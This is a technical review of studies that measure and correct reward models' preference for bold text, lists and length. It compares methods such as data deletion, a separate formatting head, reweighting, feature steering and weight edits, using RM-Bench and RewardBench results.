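Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 88.9% on Easy, 74.9% on Normal and 47.3% on Hard. Removing only its reliance on formatting would lower its Easy score by 14 points and raise its Hard score by almost 28, so some loss on Easy is expected. A fall in the Normal score, however, would suggest that the model has become worse at judging content, and an Easy score below the Normal one would suggest that it now penalises richer style.

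### Deleting the formatted pairs

The most direct remedy is to train on data without the formatting. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their UltraFeedback training set. Training on the remaining pairs brought both win rates close to 50%, but lowered average accuracy across RewardBench's four categories from 84.5% to 78.4%.

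For this test, the researchers removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so the lower score reflects weaker judgement of content rather than the loss of a formatting cue. The smaller training set could explain the drop, or the model may have learned something from the pairs deleted from it that the remaining pairs didn't provide. Training another model on a random 43% of the original training pairs would have distinguished between these explanations.

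Most of the data loss comes from deleting pairs that contain lists. At most 5.8% of UltraFeedback pairs contain bold text, so deleting only those would leave nearly all of the data.

### A separate output for formatting

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping all the pairs and giving the reward model two outputs, or heads, on top of the same language model. One head is meant to score quality and the other formatting. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can then use the quality head alone.

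Nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss makes the heads divide the work this way, so the researchers added a penalty:

penalty = |ρ(quality score, format count)| − ρ(formatting score, format count)

The format count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with the format count and the formatting score has a strong positive correlation with it. A coefficient weights the penalty relative to the main loss.

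According to the paper's text, the evaluation used only the formatting head. This is probably a misprint, because a head trained to follow formatting would give win rates near 100%, but the published rates are near 50%.

The penalty works poorly for rare formats. If no answer in a batch contains bold text, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. If exactly one does, the correlation depends entirely on how that answer's score compares with the batch average. Training then pulls the score towards the average, even if the answer is much better or worse than the others.

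How often this happens depends on the number of answers in each calculation. The full training batch had 128 pairs, but training software often splits a batch across processors. At UltraFeedback's rates, a group of eight preferred answers would contain no bold text about 77% of the time and no lists about 3% of the time.

To solve this, the researchers grouped the pairs by whether they contain the format, and skipped the penalty when a batch had no pairs with the format. The table shows the effect, and its last column averages the four RewardBench categories.

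| Training | Coefficient | Bold text win rate | List win rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Bold penalty, ungrouped | 0.1 | 56.0% | | 76.1% |
| Bold penalty, grouped | 0.1 | 54.5% | | 85.6% |
| Bold penalty, ungrouped | 0.2 | 53.5% | | 72.7% |
| Bold penalty, grouped | 0.2 | 52.5% | | 84.7% |
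| List penalty, ungrouped | 0.1 | | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| List penalty, grouped | 0.1 | | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| List penalty, ungrouped | 0.2 | | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| List penalty, grouped | 0.2 | | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Both penalties, grouped | 0.2 | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Without grouping, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 8.4 points for bold text and doesn't lower it for lists. With grouping, it doesn't lower accuracy for bold text either. The model with both penalties has about the same win rates as the one trained on the reduced data, but its accuracy is 7 points higher. A reward model can evidently judge content well without a preference for bold text or lists, at least on pairs where formatting doesn't separate the answers.

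The correction also changed how the reward model ranked chat models. Zhang and colleagues scored eight models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with a standard reward model and a corrected one. Llama 3 70B fell from second place to fifth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Formatting had apparently helped the Llama models, but the experiment had no independent ranking to show which order was better.

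### Adding pairs that count against a feature

Developers can also add training pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. The pairs have to target that feature, because reducing several other biases evidently doesn't make a reward model neutral about it. The pairs used to turn FsfairX into OffsetBias-RM targeted other biases, and they weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists. The win rate for affirmative openings fell from 59.5%, a mild advantage, to 30.5%, a clear disadvantage.

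Bharadwaj and colleagues did target structure. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer was structured, had GPT-4o add structure to the rejected answer, and kept the original preferred answer as the winner. They fine-tuned their four reward models on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary Chatbot Arena data, and did the same for the other four features.

The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The rise could be due to chance, but there was little room for improvement because the original models already chose structured answers about as often as people did. The structured answer always lost in the added pairs, so only the Arena data could keep the models from choosing structured answers too rarely.

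RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

### Reweighting the existing pairs

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, changes how much each existing pair counts. Wang and colleagues worked with a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 Skywork pairs:

1. They trained the reward model normally.
2. They sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights that still fitted the training data well.
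3. For each training pair, they measured whether its loss rose and fell across the copies together with the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. If a pair's loss tends to be low whenever the Hard loss is low, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
4. They calculated weights that should make the model better on Hard and worse on Easy, then trained a new model with them. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weights came out negative, they swapped the labels.

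On average over five runs, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. RM-Bench was both the target and the test, and the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither result comes from entirely fresh data.

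The weights mostly corrected for length. Pairs whose preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one tended to get less weight (a correlation of −0.23). The correlation for bullet points was only −0.07, and it disappeared among pairs of nearly equal length. The gain on Hard is therefore not good evidence that the new model favours lists less. However, a simpler reweighting by length alone did much worse. It left Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and caused a larger loss on RewardBench 2.

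The averages also mask large drops in accuracy on RM-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the wrong answer is a refusal. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal no more than half its length. Training on these pairs makes a reward model less likely to favour needless refusals, but also more likely to favour longer answers. The correction had reduced their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 across the dataset, and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When they set all these weights back to 1 and retrained the model, the loss on Easy for the harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The overall gain on Hard was then 14.6 points, so the correction hadn't depended on weakening those pairs.

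Setting a separate target for each of five kinds of prompt nearly eliminated this side effect. Scores rose by 10.2 points on Hard and fell by 5.6 on Easy, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. Developers can reuse the weights to some extent. Those from the first target raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

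### Switching off formatting features

SteerRM changes a reward model's internal state as the model processes an answer, without changing its weights. Sun and colleagues chose the ten sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, set them to zero, and rebuilt the internal state from the remaining features.

Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. Normal accuracy fell in all six, by an average of 1.0. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for richer style remained. Length probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, since the ten features were chosen to capture Markdown.

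The features are mostly in the earliest layers, so they should be easier to remove without affecting content, but they don't respond only to formatting. One responds to headings and code blocks, especially in software instructions, so switching it off could also remove useful information about the content.

Sun and colleagues argue that breaking the internal state into features is essential. For comparison, they calculated the average difference between the states for Markdown and plain text and subtracted it from every answer's state. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that formatting and content are entangled in the raw state.

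Subtracting the same amount from two answers' states weakens the comparison, because it leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer and can push both into states that never occurred in training. A fairer alternative would remove only the part of each state that lies along the Markdown direction.

### Editing neurons or the final layer

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, a method that fixes some of a reward model's neurons at their median values. For each of five features, including bold text but not lists or emoji, it selects the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the amount of that feature. The selected neurons made up 1.7% of those in GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

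The edit barely changed either model's accuracy on the RewardBench pairs that the researchers had grouped by which answer had more bold text.

Larger samples give the same result. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. When the two answers differed in bold text, GRM's preferred answer had more bold text 65.3% of the time before the edit and 65.0% after. For FsfairX, the share rose slightly, from 67.1% to 68.3%. The edit may have had little effect because a neuron can correlate with bold text without much influencing the score, or because other neurons carry the same information.

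Liu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with *BIASREDUCER*, also from September 2026, which edits only the last step of the calculation. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and multiplies each by a weight in a second list, w, to get the score. The researchers estimated a direction C along which h tends to change when an attribute such as formatting increases. They then changed the weights to:

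w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

When λ is 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. The value of λ chosen for each attribute is the one that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount.

The gain in accuracy depended heavily on which direction the researchers used. With the direction that their autoencoder associated with each attribute, a single edit raised Hard accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. Using the direction estimated from ordinary answers raised it by 6.2 points. But that direction includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. If well-formatted answers tend to be more complete, the edit may reduce the reward for completeness too.

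The full method combines edits for up to four of seven attributes, including one for formatting in general and one for emoji and exclamation marks together. The method picks the attributes for each new dataset without using the preferences. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on Hard, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on the Arena pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer.

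These gains are hard to interpret because the main results don't include Easy accuracy. The right choice is always the plainer answer on Hard and the shorter one in the Arena test, so a reward model that had started to penalise length and formatting would improve on both.

### Was the lost Easy accuracy useful?

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Easy to the removal of a shortcut. The results across the three splits support this in some cases but not others. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after the correction.

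| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| SteerRM on URM, features chosen on Skywork | 83.9% → 72.7% | 73.7% → 72.6% | 53.7% → 67.9% |
| SteerRM on Tulu, features chosen on Skywork | 91.9% → 54.2% | 73.8% → 63.4% | 33.9% → 62.3% |
| Patterning, chat prompts | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
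| Patterning, harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

URM came closest to losing only its reliance on formatting. Its Easy accuracy fell by 11 points, but only to the level of its Normal accuracy, which hardly changed. Removing the same ten features from Tulu lowered its Normal accuracy by 10 points and pushed its Easy accuracy well below its Normal accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu relies on these features to judge clarity or structure. Reward models built on the same language model can evidently share features but use them differently, so a correction that works on one needs to be tested on others.

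In the chat results for patterning, the Easy and Hard scores were almost equal, but both were more than 8 points below Normal. If style no longer mattered, all three should have been about the same, so matching Easy and Hard scores aren't enough to show that the reliance on style is gone. The new model may still favour one aspect of style, such as Markdown, while penalising another, such as length, so that the effects cancel in the average.

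Even a good result on RM-Bench can't show that the lost preference for formatting was worthless. The benchmark defines the right answer by its content, so a model gets no credit for choosing the more readable of two correct answers. A reward model that stopped favouring numbered steps in how-to guides would score no lower on RM-Bench's Normal setting, although readers might miss the steps. The filtered RewardBench test that Zhang and colleagues used has the same limitation. Of these studies, only Bharadwaj and colleagues' compared the models with people's choices on pairs that differed mainly in structure, and the correction didn't help on those pairs.

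### Policies trained on corrected rewards

If a correction removes useful information, policies trained on the new scores should write worse answers. Liu and colleagues trained each of two small policies with both the original reward model RM-Mistral-7B and an edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.29 with the original rewards and 4.53 with the edited ones, while its answers shrank from 331 words to 285. Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.02 with the original rewards and 4.01 with the edited ones. The edit didn't reduce quality as Claude judged it, but the researchers measured verbosity and flattery, not the use of bold text, lists or emoji.

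Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on pairs chosen by each version of their reward models. They then counted the bold markers, the pairs of asterisks at each end of a bold phrase, in its answers to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The length corrections in the table are the fixed penalty per character and the subtraction of length's estimated effect.

| Rewards used in training | Bold markers per answer | Markers per 1,000 characters |
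|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| FsfairX | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| FsfairX with estimated length effect removed | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| GRM | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| GRM with CIRM | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| GRM with fixed length penalty | 18.3 | 15.3 |

With FsfairX, Gemma used more bold text almost entirely because its answers got longer, and correcting for length brought the count back to its starting level. With GRM, the density of bold text also increased. The length penalty reduced the number of bold markers per answer but shortened the answers by a larger proportion, so the density increased further.
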